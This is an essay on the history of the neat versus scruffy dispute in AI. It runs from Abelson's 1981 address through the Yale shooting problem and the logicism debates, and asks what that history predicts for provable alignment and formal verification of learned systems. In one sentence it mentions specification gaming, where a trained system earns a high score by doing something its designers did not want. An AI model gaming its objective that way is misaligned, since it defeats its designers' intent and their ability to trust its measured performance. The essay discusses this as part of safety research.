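# The neat versus scruffy dispute in AI and what it predicts for provable alignment of learned systems

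## Neats, scruffies and what provable alignment would mean

"Neat" and "scruffy" are names for two styles of research in artificial intelligence. Neats try to derive their systems from formal principles, such as the rules of logic or probability, and to justify the systems by those principles. Scruffies build varied, ad hoc systems and judge them by whether they work. Researchers argued over the two styles from the 1970s into the early 1990s, mostly about how to give computers language and everyday knowledge. Methods that win on measured performance have since come to dominate the field, and its strongest systems are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

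Some AI safety researchers want mathematical proof that a trained network will not do certain harmful things, an aim called provable alignment. Sceptics now cite the old dispute between neats and scruffies, and reply that AI has had formal programmes before and that they lost. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what lost and on what the new proofs would prove.

### Where the words come from

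Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, brought the terms "neat" and "scruffy" into print. The Cognitive Science Society (1981) listed Abelson's talk among the major addresses of its third annual conference, held at Berkeley that August. *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (Abelson, 1981) described a young discipline in which the desire to study the mind in all its disorder conflicted with the desire to be exact. Abelson borrowed the names for people at each extreme from "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague". A neat wants things "orderly and predictable", while a scruffy seeks "the rough-and-tumble of life as it comes".

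The usual guess is that the terms were coined by Roger Schank, Abelson's collaborator at Yale, whose group wrote programs that could rephrase newspaper stories. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) credits Schank outright in *EP 4.4*, an online history of the Yale programs. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote in a 2009 history that Schank "apparently" first used the terms in the 1970s to distinguish the Yale work from John McCarthy's more theoretical work at Stanford (quoted in Gonçalves and Cozman, 2021, *The Future of AI*).

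Nilsson was right to write "apparently", because participants in *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), a discussion on the newsgroup comp.ai, remembered the terms' origin differently. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought the words first appeared in Abelson's paper but could not recall the date. Drew McDermott of Yale had always seen people credit Abelson with inventing them, in about 1980. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at Birmingham, remembered hearing the 1981 talk and thought that Abelson had attributed the distinction to Schank. Sloman's memory fits Abelson's printed text best. Minsky's is compatible with the text if he meant the first appearance in print, but the account McDermott had seen is not, since Abelson says he did not coin the terms. Nobody in the thread produced a printed use older than 1981, so the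 1970s date rests on recollection and later histories.

According to Sloman, the division existed before the names did. Through most of the 1970s, people at Stanford leaned towards logic, theorem provers and general-purpose methods, while people at MIT held that these methods could not work without a great deal of domain-specific knowledge. There were exceptions in both places. Schank, a scruffy, had come to Yale from Stanford, and David Marr, at MIT, tried to make the study of vision neat.

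Abelson openly sided with the scruffies, calling the Yale point of view "quintessentially scruffy", and used the address to consider how the two camps might meet. Abelson preferred that scruffies become neater rather than neats scruffier, because a researcher who cares first about formal tractability will take up only the problems that the formalism can handle. Abelson's cautionary example came from anthropology, where formal models had described kinship terms elegantly with a handful of components, such as sex and generation. Anthropologists hoped to extend the method to culture at large, but they found very little outside kinship and pronouns that was so orderly.

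Abelson also criticized his own group at Yale. Schank and Abelson's programs relied on "scripts", stereotyped sequences of events such as a visit to a restaurant. One early program would have accepted a script in which the customer eats the bill and hands the food to the cashier. Real constraints ruled out such a script, but the Yale group had left them largely implicit, and Abelson wanted them spelled out.

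The names soon became tools in the dispute. Poirier (2025) argues in *Neat Versus Scruffy* that AI researchers in the United States and Europe used them in the 1970s and 1980s to identify the beliefs behind a design, to shift legitimacy and authority towards some approaches, and to set the boundaries of symbolic AI (the branch of AI that represents knowledge in explicit symbols). Abelson's address supports this. He reports that one camp told the other that its work might be science but had nothing to do with cognition, and the other camp replied that the first camp's work might be about cognition but had nothing to do with science.

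The labels fitted individual researchers only loosely. Patrick Hayes, whom many regard as the archetypal neat, said in an interview for Poirier's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge representation in scruffy worlds* (2018), that Schank had once called him a neat with a scruffy heart, which he took as a great compliment. Poirier's conference paper *Pluralizing Logics* (2018) describes as neglected the researchers from both traditions who published attempts to combine the two.

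Writers still disagree about who was a neat and who was a scruffy. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was an attempt to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it determinedly scruffy, but Gonçalves and Cozman put Lenat among the neats because the project emphasized sound reasoning and expressed its facts in formal logic. In the entry *neats vs. scruffies* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, neats want programs to reason as people report reasoning, and scruffies do not care. Abelson described nearly the reverse, with the Yale scruffies prizing psychological realism.

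So which camp "won" depends on how the camps are defined. The definitions at the start of this section leave out likeness to human thought and keep only the part of the dispute that bears on proof.

### Building a system and showing that it works

Even that part includes two questions, how to build a system and how to show that it works, and the labels "neat" and "scruffy" don't distinguish between them.

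In the 1970s the two answers tended to go together. McCarthy wanted a program's knowledge to consist of logical sentences, so that its conclusions were justified because they followed from those sentences. Schank's group assembled scripts, plans and goals, and ran the result on stories to show that it worked. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and a critic of the field, objected to this kind of evidence. In a passage that Wardrip-Fruin quotes, he wrote that Schank had not shown the scheme to be anything beyond "a collection of heuristics" suited to particular kinds of example. He could have made the same objection to a program built any other way.

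Neural networks split the pair. A network is a mathematical function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training starts from arbitrary parameters, measures the network's average error L(θ) on a set of examples, and changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the rule is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Repeat this many times and the error on the examples falls. Everything in the rule has an exact definition, and a student can prove that, for a smooth error function, a small enough step reduces the error unless the gradient is already zero. By the standards of the 1970s this is very neat indeed.

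The rule doesn't settle how the finished network will behave on an input outside the examples, so researchers mostly have to test it. In the 1996 thread, Sloman called it a "strange twist" that the neural-network revival of the 1980s rested on "much neat mathematics", but the behaviour of the networks on non-trivial problems turned out "pretty scruffy and hard to understand".

The same split explains an odd reversal in the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Gonçalves and Cozman recount that an earlier edition described speech recognition's move from ad hoc designs to hidden Markov models, which are statistical models fitted to recorded speech, and noted that some people called this a victory of the neats. The 2020 edition suggests that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may be a resurgence of the scruffies. Both methods have a mathematical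 basis and get their parameters from data, so Gonçalves and Cozman fairly ask in what sense deep learning lacks a theory. One answer is that its theory covers the training procedure much better than the trained network.

A system can also have the opposite combination, a messy origin and a tidy proof. A programmer can write a sorting routine by trial and error, with no principle in mind, and still prove afterwards that its output always comes out in order. The proof depends only on the finished routine, not on how the programmer arrived at it. Provable alignment is mostly a proposal of this kind. Training would still produce the system, and researchers would use neat methods only to show that the result is safe.

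This weakens the argument from history but does not refute it. The neats lost the contest over how to build intelligent systems, but that alone does not show that nobody can prove things about the systems that won. It would be evidence for that conclusion if both difficulties had the same cause. For instance, if the disorder of everyday life, which made common sense so hard to put into axioms, makes "harm" just as hard to define, then the neats' defeat is a reason to doubt that alignment can be proved.

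### The vocabulary of proof

A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from parameters set by training rather than from rules that someone wrote. In a spam filter, for example, training adjusts numerical weights until the filter's classifications match those of people who have already sorted thousands of messages.

A lift is a better example for the other terms, because engineers write its rules by hand. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the motor never runs while the door is open".

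*Formal verification* is mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking it, that a system meets its specification in every case covered. Imagine a simple lift with eight floors, a door that is open or shut, and a motor that is on or off. That makes 32 combinations. A computer can start from the lift's resting state, follow every move that the control program allows, and confirm that none of them leads to a running motor and an open door. Someone who rode the lift a thousand times might never meet the one sequence of button presses that goes wrong. In symbols, the verifier establishes

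for every x in X, φ(x, f(x)) holds

where f is the system, φ is the specification and X is the set of cases covered. Tests establish the same thing for a finite sample of X. Neither method establishes anything about cases outside X.

Some requirements depend on more than the control program. Whether a lift car always stops within two centimetres of floor level also depends on the weight of the passengers, the stretch of the cable and the grip of the brakes. To prove that it does, an engineer needs a *world model*, a formal description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. If the model assumes at most ten passengers, the proof does not cover a ride with fourteen.

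The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to guarantee what it seems to: the specification, the world model, the proof checker and the hardware. In the lift, it includes the switch that senses the door. If chewing gum holds the switch down, the control program receives the signal for "shut" and starts the motor with the door open, even though the proof contains no mistake.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The case for a hospital lift might combine the proof about the control program with load tests on the cable, an inspection schedule and a limit on passengers. The same lift would need a new case if it were installed in a mine.

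### What a proof might cover

People who argue about whether anyone can "prove an AI safe" often have different objects in mind, and the objects differ enormously in difficulty.

At the small end is a property of a single network output. Take a network that labels photographs and a particular photograph x of a stop sign. A verifier might prove that no alteration of the pixels, so long as each changes by at most some small amount ε, will change the label:

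for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. A statement like this needs no world model, because everything in it is arithmetic on the network's own inputs and outputs. It also leaves a lot out. The original label might be wrong, the next photograph might come from another angle, and the car that carries the camera might ignore the label.

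A proof about a whole deployed system, such as a self-driving car, has to cover the network, cameras, planning software and brakes, as well as the road users around the car. The requirement might be that the car does not hit anyone who crosses at walking pace. The world model then has to describe how pedestrians move. Because pedestrians are not fully predictable, the proof will more likely give an upper bound, under the model, on the hourly probability of such a collision than rule one out entirely. If the model is wrong about pedestrians, the bound may be wrong too.

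Provable alignment here means proving that a learned system will not violate a *stated* safety requirement, or that the probability of a violation is below some bound. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for doing this, which combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee.

"Alignment" in the full sense requires far more. An aligned system does what people want, or what they would want on reflection, in everything it does, including in situations that nobody thought to list. Proving that a system is aligned would require a specification of what people want, and no one has written one that people agree on. A comparison in Abelson's address applies here, although Abelson was criticising linguists who hoped to explain thought by formal analysis of language. Abelson said that one could study the physics of an idealised bat and ball for ever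 and learn a lot about trajectories without finding out what a run or an inning is, because people invented those rules on top of the physics. Likewise, no one can read harm, honesty or consent directly off a network's outputs.

Results on one of these scales are therefore weak evidence about the other. A method that proves the stop-sign property for a very large network does little to help define honesty, and the lack of an agreed account of human values is no reason to doubt a proof that an AI agent cannot write to a particular folder.

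### Three readings of the history

Arguments that use the neat versus scruffy dispute to draw conclusions about provable alignment rely on one of three readings of what happened in it. The grouping and the names are this report's own.

On the *displacement* reading, which sceptics hold, formal methods lose out whenever systems become complex, so provable alignment will fail as earlier formal programmes did. If this is right, proofs will cover a shrinking share of what networks do as the networks grow, and developers will keep relying on tests. Sloman's contribution to the 1996 thread comes close to supplying a mechanism. Sloman argued that working intelligent systems will always be scruffy because errors are inevitable in a changing world that the system only partly perceives, and because finding the inconsistencies in a large store of information and working out what to undo after a mistake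 are both intractable. Sloman wished it were otherwise, and offered the argument, with some irony, as a neat theory of why the systems would not be neat. But the argument concerns whether the whole contents of a mind can be kept in order, so it is weaker against a proof of one narrow property.

On the *succession* reading, working systems come first and theory follows. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) blamed the rigidity of symbolic AI on an excessive concern with consistency and provability. He thought provability would ultimately be "a proper concern" but was premature in so immature a subject. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued similarly after a speaker compared machine learning to alchemy in a 2017 lecture. In the reply that Gonçalves and Cozman quote, he pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics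 and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

If the succession reading is right, guarantees for learned systems should arrive once the designs settle down. That forecast is less encouraging for safety engineers than for scientists, because the guarantees could arrive after dangerous systems are already in use. Steam engines worked for about a century before thermodynamics, and boilers burst in the meantime. The succession reading doesn't predict how long the delay would be for learned systems.

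The *division-of-labour* reading separates two uses of formal methods that the labels confuse. They lost out as a way to build intelligence, but they survive as a way to check the systems around it. On this reading, we should expect proofs about access controls, cryptographic protocols and the ordinary software through which a network acts, while the network's own judgement still has to be tested. Minsky's 1990 essay also called for a partnership, with "scruffier" machinery complementing each formally neat method, but inside a single artificial mind rather than between a mind and the systems around it.

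Each of these readings can be right about a different object. Displacement might hold for alignment in the full sense but fail for a folder's write permissions. The readings differ most clearly about networks that are too large for anyone to verify today. If displacement is right, the gap between what such networks do and what anyone can prove about them will keep widening, whereas if succession is right, it should eventually narrow. If the last reading is right and labour divides, the gap matters less than it seems for some harms, because the verified software around the network would block the harmful action whatever the network produced.

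## What the two camps argued, 1958 to 1991

The neats and scruffies wrote a great deal about why formal programmes stalled. Most of it is advocacy by people with a stake in the answer, but some of it uses worked examples small enough for a reader to check. A leading neat helped produce the most damaging of these examples.

### The Advice Taker and naive physics

In November 1958 John McCarthy, then at MIT, described a program he had not yet written at a symposium in Teddington, near London. Marvin Minsky also gave a paper there, according to a progress report by the two men, and they planned to design the program together. McCarthy later called that plan wishful thinking, since Minsky's approach to AI turned out to be quite different.

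McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described the Advice Taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal logic and act on what it deduced from them. A user could improve it by telling it something, without needing to know how it worked inside. McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows.

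McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts from facts about where things are:

at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

It also has the facts walkable(home) and drivable(county), and a rule for each way of travelling. The man can walk from one thing to another if he is at the first and both are in the same walkable place. The desk and the car are both at home, home is walkable, and the man is at the desk, so he can walk to the car. A similar rule lets him drive from home to the airport. Further premises join the two steps into a plan and turn the plan into a command. The last line of the deduction is do(go(desk, car, walking)), and the program acts on it.

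Much of the appeal of such a plan was that anyone could check each step. But McCarthy didn't say how the program would pick out these 16 premises from everything it knew, or how it would choose which deductions to make. He wrote that any intelligence the Advice Taker had would lie in the procedures that chose the premises. So even in the founding paper of the neat tradition, deducing from the premises was easier than selecting them. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the meeting that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In what he admitted was a slight caricature, he also objected to the assumption that a machine could do difficult things if someone specified its program carelessly enough.

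McCarthy also considered machines that learn by trying out arbitrary behaviours, for instance in simulated nerve nets. He objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and that a small change in behaviour that a person can state in a sentence has no simple counterpart in the net. Gradient descent, the training rule described above, has largely overcome the first difficulty because it does not search blindly. The second remains, and it matters for proof because even a rule as short as "Never reveal a password" does not correspond to a short list of parameters that someone could inspect.

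Twenty years later Patrick Hayes, then at the University of Essex, proposed a much larger version of the logical half of the plan. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978) called for researchers to write down everything ordinary people know about the physical world and to work out later how a program might use it. They would write it in first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects of a kind. Hayes knew the resulting theory would be false as physics. He was trying to record what people believe about liquids and solids, and he used his own beliefs as the source.

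McCarthy welcomed the general direction of Hayes's work in 1978, but by October 1986 he thought Hayes was on the wrong track. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he complained that Hayes based the whole formalism on regions of space and time, which most everyday reasoning does not need. He also wrote that everyday physics is hard because situations have no clear boundary, the quantities are unknown, and often no precise theory applies. If someone drops a barometer off a roof and times the fall, the formula s = ½gt² gives the height of the building. The person still needs common sense to choose that formula and think of looking at a watch. In terms of proof, a world model can be exact while the decision to use it rests on judgement that nobody has formalised.

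### The Yale shooting problem

The everyday rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them caused the most famous trouble. Suppose John wakes up and then eats breakfast. In classical logic, we cannot conclude that he is still awake unless an axiom states that breakfast leaves people awake, and a full description of a morning would need a huge number of such axioms. McCarthy and Hayes had named this the frame problem.

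In the late 1970s, logicians including McCarthy began to develop nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, can use a predicate AB, for "abnormal". Under one axiom, every fact stays true after every event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription then allows only the abnormalities that the axioms force, which keeps the assumed change as small as possible.

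Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the rule on a very short story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person. Write T(f, s) for "fact f is true in situation s" and RESULT(e, s) for the situation that event e produces. The axioms are:

1. T(ALIVE, S₀)
2. For every s, T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s))
3. For every s, if T(LOADED, s), then AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) and T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s))
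4. For every f, e and s, if T(f, s) and not AB(f, e, s), then T(f, RESULT(e, s))

Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the situations after the loading, the wait and the shot. At least one abnormality must occur. If there were none, axiom 4 would keep the gun loaded through the wait, and axiom 3 would then make the shot abnormal, a contradiction. The fewest abnormalities a story can have is therefore one, and two different stories have exactly one.

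| | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading (S₁) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting (S₂) | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting (S₃) | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends "alive" | the wait ends "loaded" |

A reader gets the intended story by working forwards. Nothing forces an abnormality during the loading or the wait, so the gun is still loaded at S₂ and the shot kills the victim. Valid reasoning also leads to another story, which the reader gets by starting at the end and assuming that the shot is not abnormal. By axiom 3, the gun was not loaded at S₂. But axiom 2 makes it loaded at S₁, so by axiom 4 something abnormal happened during the wait. The gun unloaded itself, and the victim lives.

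Circumscription permits only conclusions that hold in every minimal story. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both stories are minimal. It therefore follows only that the victim is alive or dead after the shot. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, one of them McDermott's own, and with a different way of representing time. The paper won a prize at the 1986 national AI conference, according to a review of its journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

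The example shows that a sound derivation can satisfy a specification in a way its author did not intend. Here the mistake was visible because the expected conclusion did not follow. The same mistake could go unnoticed in a safety proof. If the specification were "as little change as possible", a checker would correctly accept the story in which the gun unloads itself. Modern specification failures have the same form, with a trained system earning a high score by doing something its designers did not want.

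McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, gave a simpler example, which he credited to his Stanford colleague Vladimir Lifschitz, and which locates the omission exactly. A program tries to put block A on block B (call its success a₁) and then to put B on block C (a₂). If A goes onto B, B cannot move, because it has something on top of it. The axioms are:

¬ab₁ → a₁  a₁ → ¬a₂  ¬ab₂ → a₂

We expect the first move to succeed and block the second. But the middle axiom is logically equivalent to "not both a₁ and a₂", which treats the two moves alike, and the outer axioms differ only in their numbers. Swapping the numbers therefore leaves the meaning of the whole set unchanged, so any method that depends only on which combinations of facts make the axioms true must treat the two outcomes alike. The people who wrote the axioms knew that one move comes earlier and causes the other to fail, but they did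 not include that knowledge in the axioms.

Yoav Shoham and Lifschitz quickly proposed repairs. Shoham's was to prefer stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. Lifschitz's was a form of circumscription that can give earlier events priority. Hanks and McDermott objected that both repairs gave up the original hope of a simple rule that works regardless of the problem. They argued that someone now had to find the right preference for each problem and justify it on separate grounds: "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion."

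Preferring late changes also has faults. Hanks and McDermott noted that if years had passed before the shot, one might reasonably suppose that the gun was no longer loaded. McCarthy pointed out that people sometimes reason from the present to the past. If a parked car is missing on Friday, a preference for late changes dates the theft to the last possible moment, for no good reason. In 1989, Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation* offered another repair, in which the abnormality of a situation does not depend on the history that led to it. They wrote that the problem had already drawn such a "flurry of responses" that it was hard to imagine what another could add.

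The number of repairs supports both camps. Logicians could fix the fault once they saw it, but they saw it because the story was so short that everybody already knew how it should end. Hanks and McDermott had in effect tested whether the logics gave the answers that their users intended. They remarked that few others had checked this, and that logicians had mostly studied the logics' technical properties while people with practical problems had used default rules by intuition.

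### McDermott's recantation and the replies

In 1987 McDermott published "A Critique of Pure Reason" in *Computational Intelligence*. The paper attacked a position he had held himself. Reichgelt (1987), who summarised it for another journal, listed him with Hayes and McCarthy among those who had held that position.

McDermott called that position logicism. Logicists shared the view of almost everyone in AI that programs need a lot of knowledge. They added that researchers can and should write this knowledge down before they write the programs, and that logic is the right notation because it has an exact theory of meaning. This approach makes sense if much of thinking consists of deducing conclusions from known facts. McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". A person who finds an empty soda cup and infers how it got there has not deduced anything.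 A program also can't determine by deduction alone whether a bent paper clip would serve as a key ring.

McDermott argued against six defences that a logicist might offer. One was to add a "metatheory", a second set of sentences specifying how the program should use the first. He answered that there was nothing to say about this idea in general and too much to say about any particular case. If metatheories could do anything at all, he wrote, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

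In *On McDermott's First Critique*, David Israel (1987), a philosopher at the research institute SRI, compared McDermott, a lapsed believer in logic, to the familiar ex-Communist who is fiercer than the born conservative. But Israel wrote that McDermott had not quite become more hostile to logic than "the most illogical scruffie".

Jon Doyle, who had built one of the early nonmonotonic logics with McDermott, accepted most of the critique but defended formal specification. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so each inference has benefits and drawbacks. Most valid deductions are a waste of time, and two agents with identical beliefs may be intelligent or stupid depending on what they want. He concluded that deduction is a poor theory of thought. But he argued that none of this counts against "formalization or specification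 prior to implementation", which he considered the lasting attraction of the logicist method and wanted to extend to an agent's preferences and plans. He conceded that most of the known formal concepts seemed inadequate for the purpose.

Provable alignment needs only the part of the neat position that Doyle kept. Someone who wants to prove that an agent will not delete a backup has to state that requirement, but does not have to believe that the agent thinks in deductions. Doyle's concession about missing concepts applies to words like "harm" at least as much as to the psychology he had in mind.

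Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik, who built knowledge-based systems at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, criticised the part that Doyle had kept. Experts often leave details that a program needs out of textbooks and interviews. Bobrow and Stefik (1987) argued in *Searching Beyond Reason* that the way to find these details is to build a program, let the expert see it do something stupid, and ask what it was missing. They compared writing the knowledge down first with a style of programming "in which one must first get the specifications right", and called the armchair version "Aristotelian science at its worst".

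In 1987, two opponents of logicism still wanted to use logic for its original purpose, which was to let people examine the output of a reasoning process and see the assumptions and steps behind the conclusion. Their position is close to the division-of-labour reading. It also leaves a difficulty for safety work, because building a system, watching for stupid behaviour and correcting it is a good way to discover a specification only as long as the early mistakes do little harm.

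McCarthy called McDermott's paper a "recantation" and was "not discouraged". He had never thought that the logical approach, or any other, would be easy. He insisted in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* that logic was "the only game in town", and that anyone who devised a better formalism for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. McCarthy's group had produced two solutions to the shooting problem within months, though he allowed that McDermott might "be lucky and find a really difficult problem".

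In answer to the remark that people do not prove that their plans will work, McCarthy replied that they do something very like it within a model of the situation. Setting up the correspondence between the model and the world, and becoming convinced that it is good enough, involves "other kinds of reasoning as well as deduction". So even McCarthy, the most committed logicist, put the adequacy of the world model outside the proof. He did not claim that logic could remove this limit, and advocates of guaranteed safety face the same one.

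*Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, a 1986 draft from Stanford, recast McDermott's complaint as a question of which inferences a system can usefully carry out as deductions, whether or not people make them that way. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and Euclid's successors can prove it. Recognising that a program tests for prime numbers was not a deduction until somebody gave the programming language a formal semantics. The draft's argument is a form of the succession reading, but it acknowledges that each time mathematicians brought a new part of the world into deductive form, it took many years and often major inventions. Its evidence consists of successes, though, and these cannot show that common sense or harm will also be formalised.

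Carl Hewitt of MIT thought that McDermott had missed the root problem. He argued that large bodies of knowledge come from many sources and contradict themselves, so people work with many small, consistent theories that disagree with one another. In an example from *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) described one theory which implies that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California is safe on 1 July 1987 and another which implies that it is not. An organisation cannot choose between them by deduction and needs debate and negotiation to decide.

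Hewitt did not write out the two theories, so the example is only an illustration. But the limit it describes is real, because a proof of safety persuades only those who accept its assumptions. The proof can still be useful. Hewitt called deduction "an extremely powerful and useful tool" for exploring what follows inside one theory, and two parties who disagree about a reactor benefit from seeing which assumption divides them.

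### The scruffy case, and its failures

The scruffies also had a positive case. Roger Schank and his students held that the hard problem was the content of knowledge and its organisation in memory, and that people reason largely from particular experiences. Lawrence Birnbaum, who worked at the Institute for the Learning Sciences, which Schank founded at Northwestern University, defended this view against the logicist Nils Nilsson. *Rigor mortis* (Birnbaum, 1991) opens with a story about a colleague who considered Herbrand's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, one of the most important things to teach in a first AI course. Birnbaum told it partly to show that a good story usually makes a point better than abstract argument.

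Birnbaum credited the logicists with showing that the content of knowledge deserves study in its own right. His main technical objection was about contradiction. A mind that learns from perception will pick up some false beliefs, and these will conflict with true ones. In classical logic a single contradiction implies every statement, so one such conflict makes a whole store of knowledge meaningless. Birnbaum wanted an account of meaning in which coherence comes in degrees.

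The objection is weaker against a short specification than against everything a mind believes, because people can check a short specification for consistency. But it does apply to large world models. If the assumptions behind a safety proof contradict each other, a verifier can use them to "prove" that any system is safe.

Birnbaum also cited arguments that proving software correct was unlikely to be possible or useful in practice, and he doubted that AI systems would be any easier. Unlike most of what the two camps wrote, this is a forecast, so it can be tested against the later record of software proofs.

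Minsky based his case for the scruffy side on the brain. In *The Society of Mind* (1985), he attributed his failure to find "a tidy base of neatly ordered principles" to the nature of the mind, whose power he thought came from the messy ways its parts connect. In his essay on neats and scruffies, which *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991, he criticised both sides' preferred systems. He argued that purely symbolic systems handled loose analogies badly and purely numerical networks reasoned badly, so he called for the partnership mentioned earlier. Nilsson later replied that a computer intelligence need not be a kludge just because the brain is one.

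The scruffies' own programs also stalled. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, which *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) described as programs intended to embody the knowledge and ability of an expert. Many stored this knowledge as separate if–then rules, called production rules, and their builders hoped that a system would grow as people added more rules. Bobrow and Stefik, who were on the builders' side, compared the "ultimate disappointment" of this hope with the logicists' own. They wrote that "it takes knowledge to add knowledge", because new rules interact with old ones and someone who understands the system has to put each piece in its place. A similar hope in the 1970s, that researchers would discover one exceptionally powerful general search method, had also failed.

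Logical axioms and ad hoc rules both disappointed people who expected to add knowledge piece by piece, so excessive formality cannot fully explain the disappointment. A better candidate is that both approaches required people to write the knowledge by hand. A trained network gets its knowledge from data, but somebody still has to write, or at least approve, its specification.

### Sloman, Bundy and Nilsson

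Aaron Sloman gave three reasons why working minds must be partly scruffy: hidden inconsistencies, unavoidable errors and the difficulty of undoing mistakes. Inconsistencies can stay hidden because checking for them can take too much computation. To check 300 yes-or-no statements for consistency by brute force, a program would have to go through 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Shortcuts often reduce the work, but not reliably.

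In the 1996 discussion with Engelson and colleagues, Sloman also explained how the disorder builds up. A mind that has to act quickly cannot work everything out afresh, so it stores results for reuse. If an early belief turns out to be wrong, the error has already spread to many stored conclusions, and the system corrects them piecemeal as each one causes trouble. Sloman thought this might be one reason people are not immortal, because starting again with a fairly clean sheet is easier than patching an ever larger mess.

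On this account, faster computers reduce the problem, but only an infinitely fast brain would escape it. A proof can avoid the problem by treating the agent's beliefs as unknown and covering every action the agent could take. For example, a lock on a folder holds whether or not the program trying to open it has consistent beliefs.

Sloman had debated the question in 1989 with Alan Bundy, an Edinburgh researcher known for work on automated theorem proving, and the two published their contributions the following year. Sloman recalled that Bundy "was more optimistic about the prospects for neatness". Both men liked neat theories, but they disagreed about how far the world's complexity limits such theories.

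Nilsson came to think that AI needed both camps because the field was still immature. In his 2009 history he wrote that scruffies are better at exploring beyond the edge of established theory, and that neats help to codify the new knowledge so that people can teach and remember it. This is hard to fault as a description of research, but as a guide to safety it omits the period between exploring and codifying, when people may already depend on the system. Nilsson had sounded less even-handed in his earlier reply to McDermott. In a passage Birnbaum quotes, he wrote that AI researchers had no special claim on procedures, as opposed to declarative knowledge. Birnbaum called this a political proposition rather than a scientific one, since it would put vision, emotion and the control of movement outside AI.

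### How far to trust the participants

Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had co-written one of the first AI programs, warned readers to beware of histories by participants, including his own. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he described himself as a partisan in some of the events. He listed, with rough dates, more than thirty disputes that had divided or shaped the field, such as procedural versus declarative representation and toy versus real tasks. "Neat versus scruffy" is not among them, although Abelson had used the names in public two years earlier. At least one well-placed observer therefore saw a number of smaller divides that came and went at different times, rather than the single great divide that people now cite.

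Newell often wrote as if an issue had caused a change in the field, though he admitted that this was "in general illegitimate". He thought an issue was at best a public sign of many scientists' varying beliefs, which together led to the change. The same caution applies to any claim that logicism declined because of the frame problem, or because McDermott abandoned logicism. Researchers also change approaches because of money, computers or a rival's success.

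The testimony is better evidence of what the difficulties were than of what effects they had. A reader can derive both stories about the gun, so they don't depend on anyone's honesty. McDermott's loss of faith, McCarthy's open question about premises, and Bobrow and Stefik's disappointment with rules also deserve weight, because they are admissions against interest. But none of the replies to McDermott reported a trial of a logical program and a scruffy one on the same task. Without such trials, or at least counts of what researchers were doing, like Paul Cohen's 1991 survey, nobody could tell whether the difficulties that troubled the neats decided the outcome.

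## Literature counts and head-to-head trials, 1971 to 2020

In 1990 formal work still made up most of the programme at the main American AI conference. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) classified the AAAI-90 papers by their goals and by the methods used to persuade readers that those goals had been met. One person read the 160 accepted papers and left out ten that he did not understand or that did not fit the scheme. Another belonged to no class, which left 149.

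Cohen called a paper model-centred if it defined a formal model, proved theorems about one, or presented or analysed an algorithm. A system-centred paper described a program with several components, built for a task too large for one algorithm. Cohen associated model-centred papers with the neat style and system-centred papers with the scruffy style, but the match is approximate, because 36 of the model-centred papers dealt only with algorithms.

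| | Model-centred | System-centred | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 104 | 37 | 8 |
| Gave only abstract examples, or none | 79 (76%) | 4 (11%) | 3 |
| Demonstrated performance | 31 (30%) | 8 (22%) | 5 |
| Had some expectation beyond "it works" | 23 (22%) | 4 (11%) | 5 |

Across the whole conference, 30% of the papers demonstrated performance in some way and 17% stated a hypothesis or prediction. While 89% gave at least one example, only 42% described any trials beyond it. The standard was generous, since a paper passed if it measured one aspect of performance over a reasonably large sample of problems.

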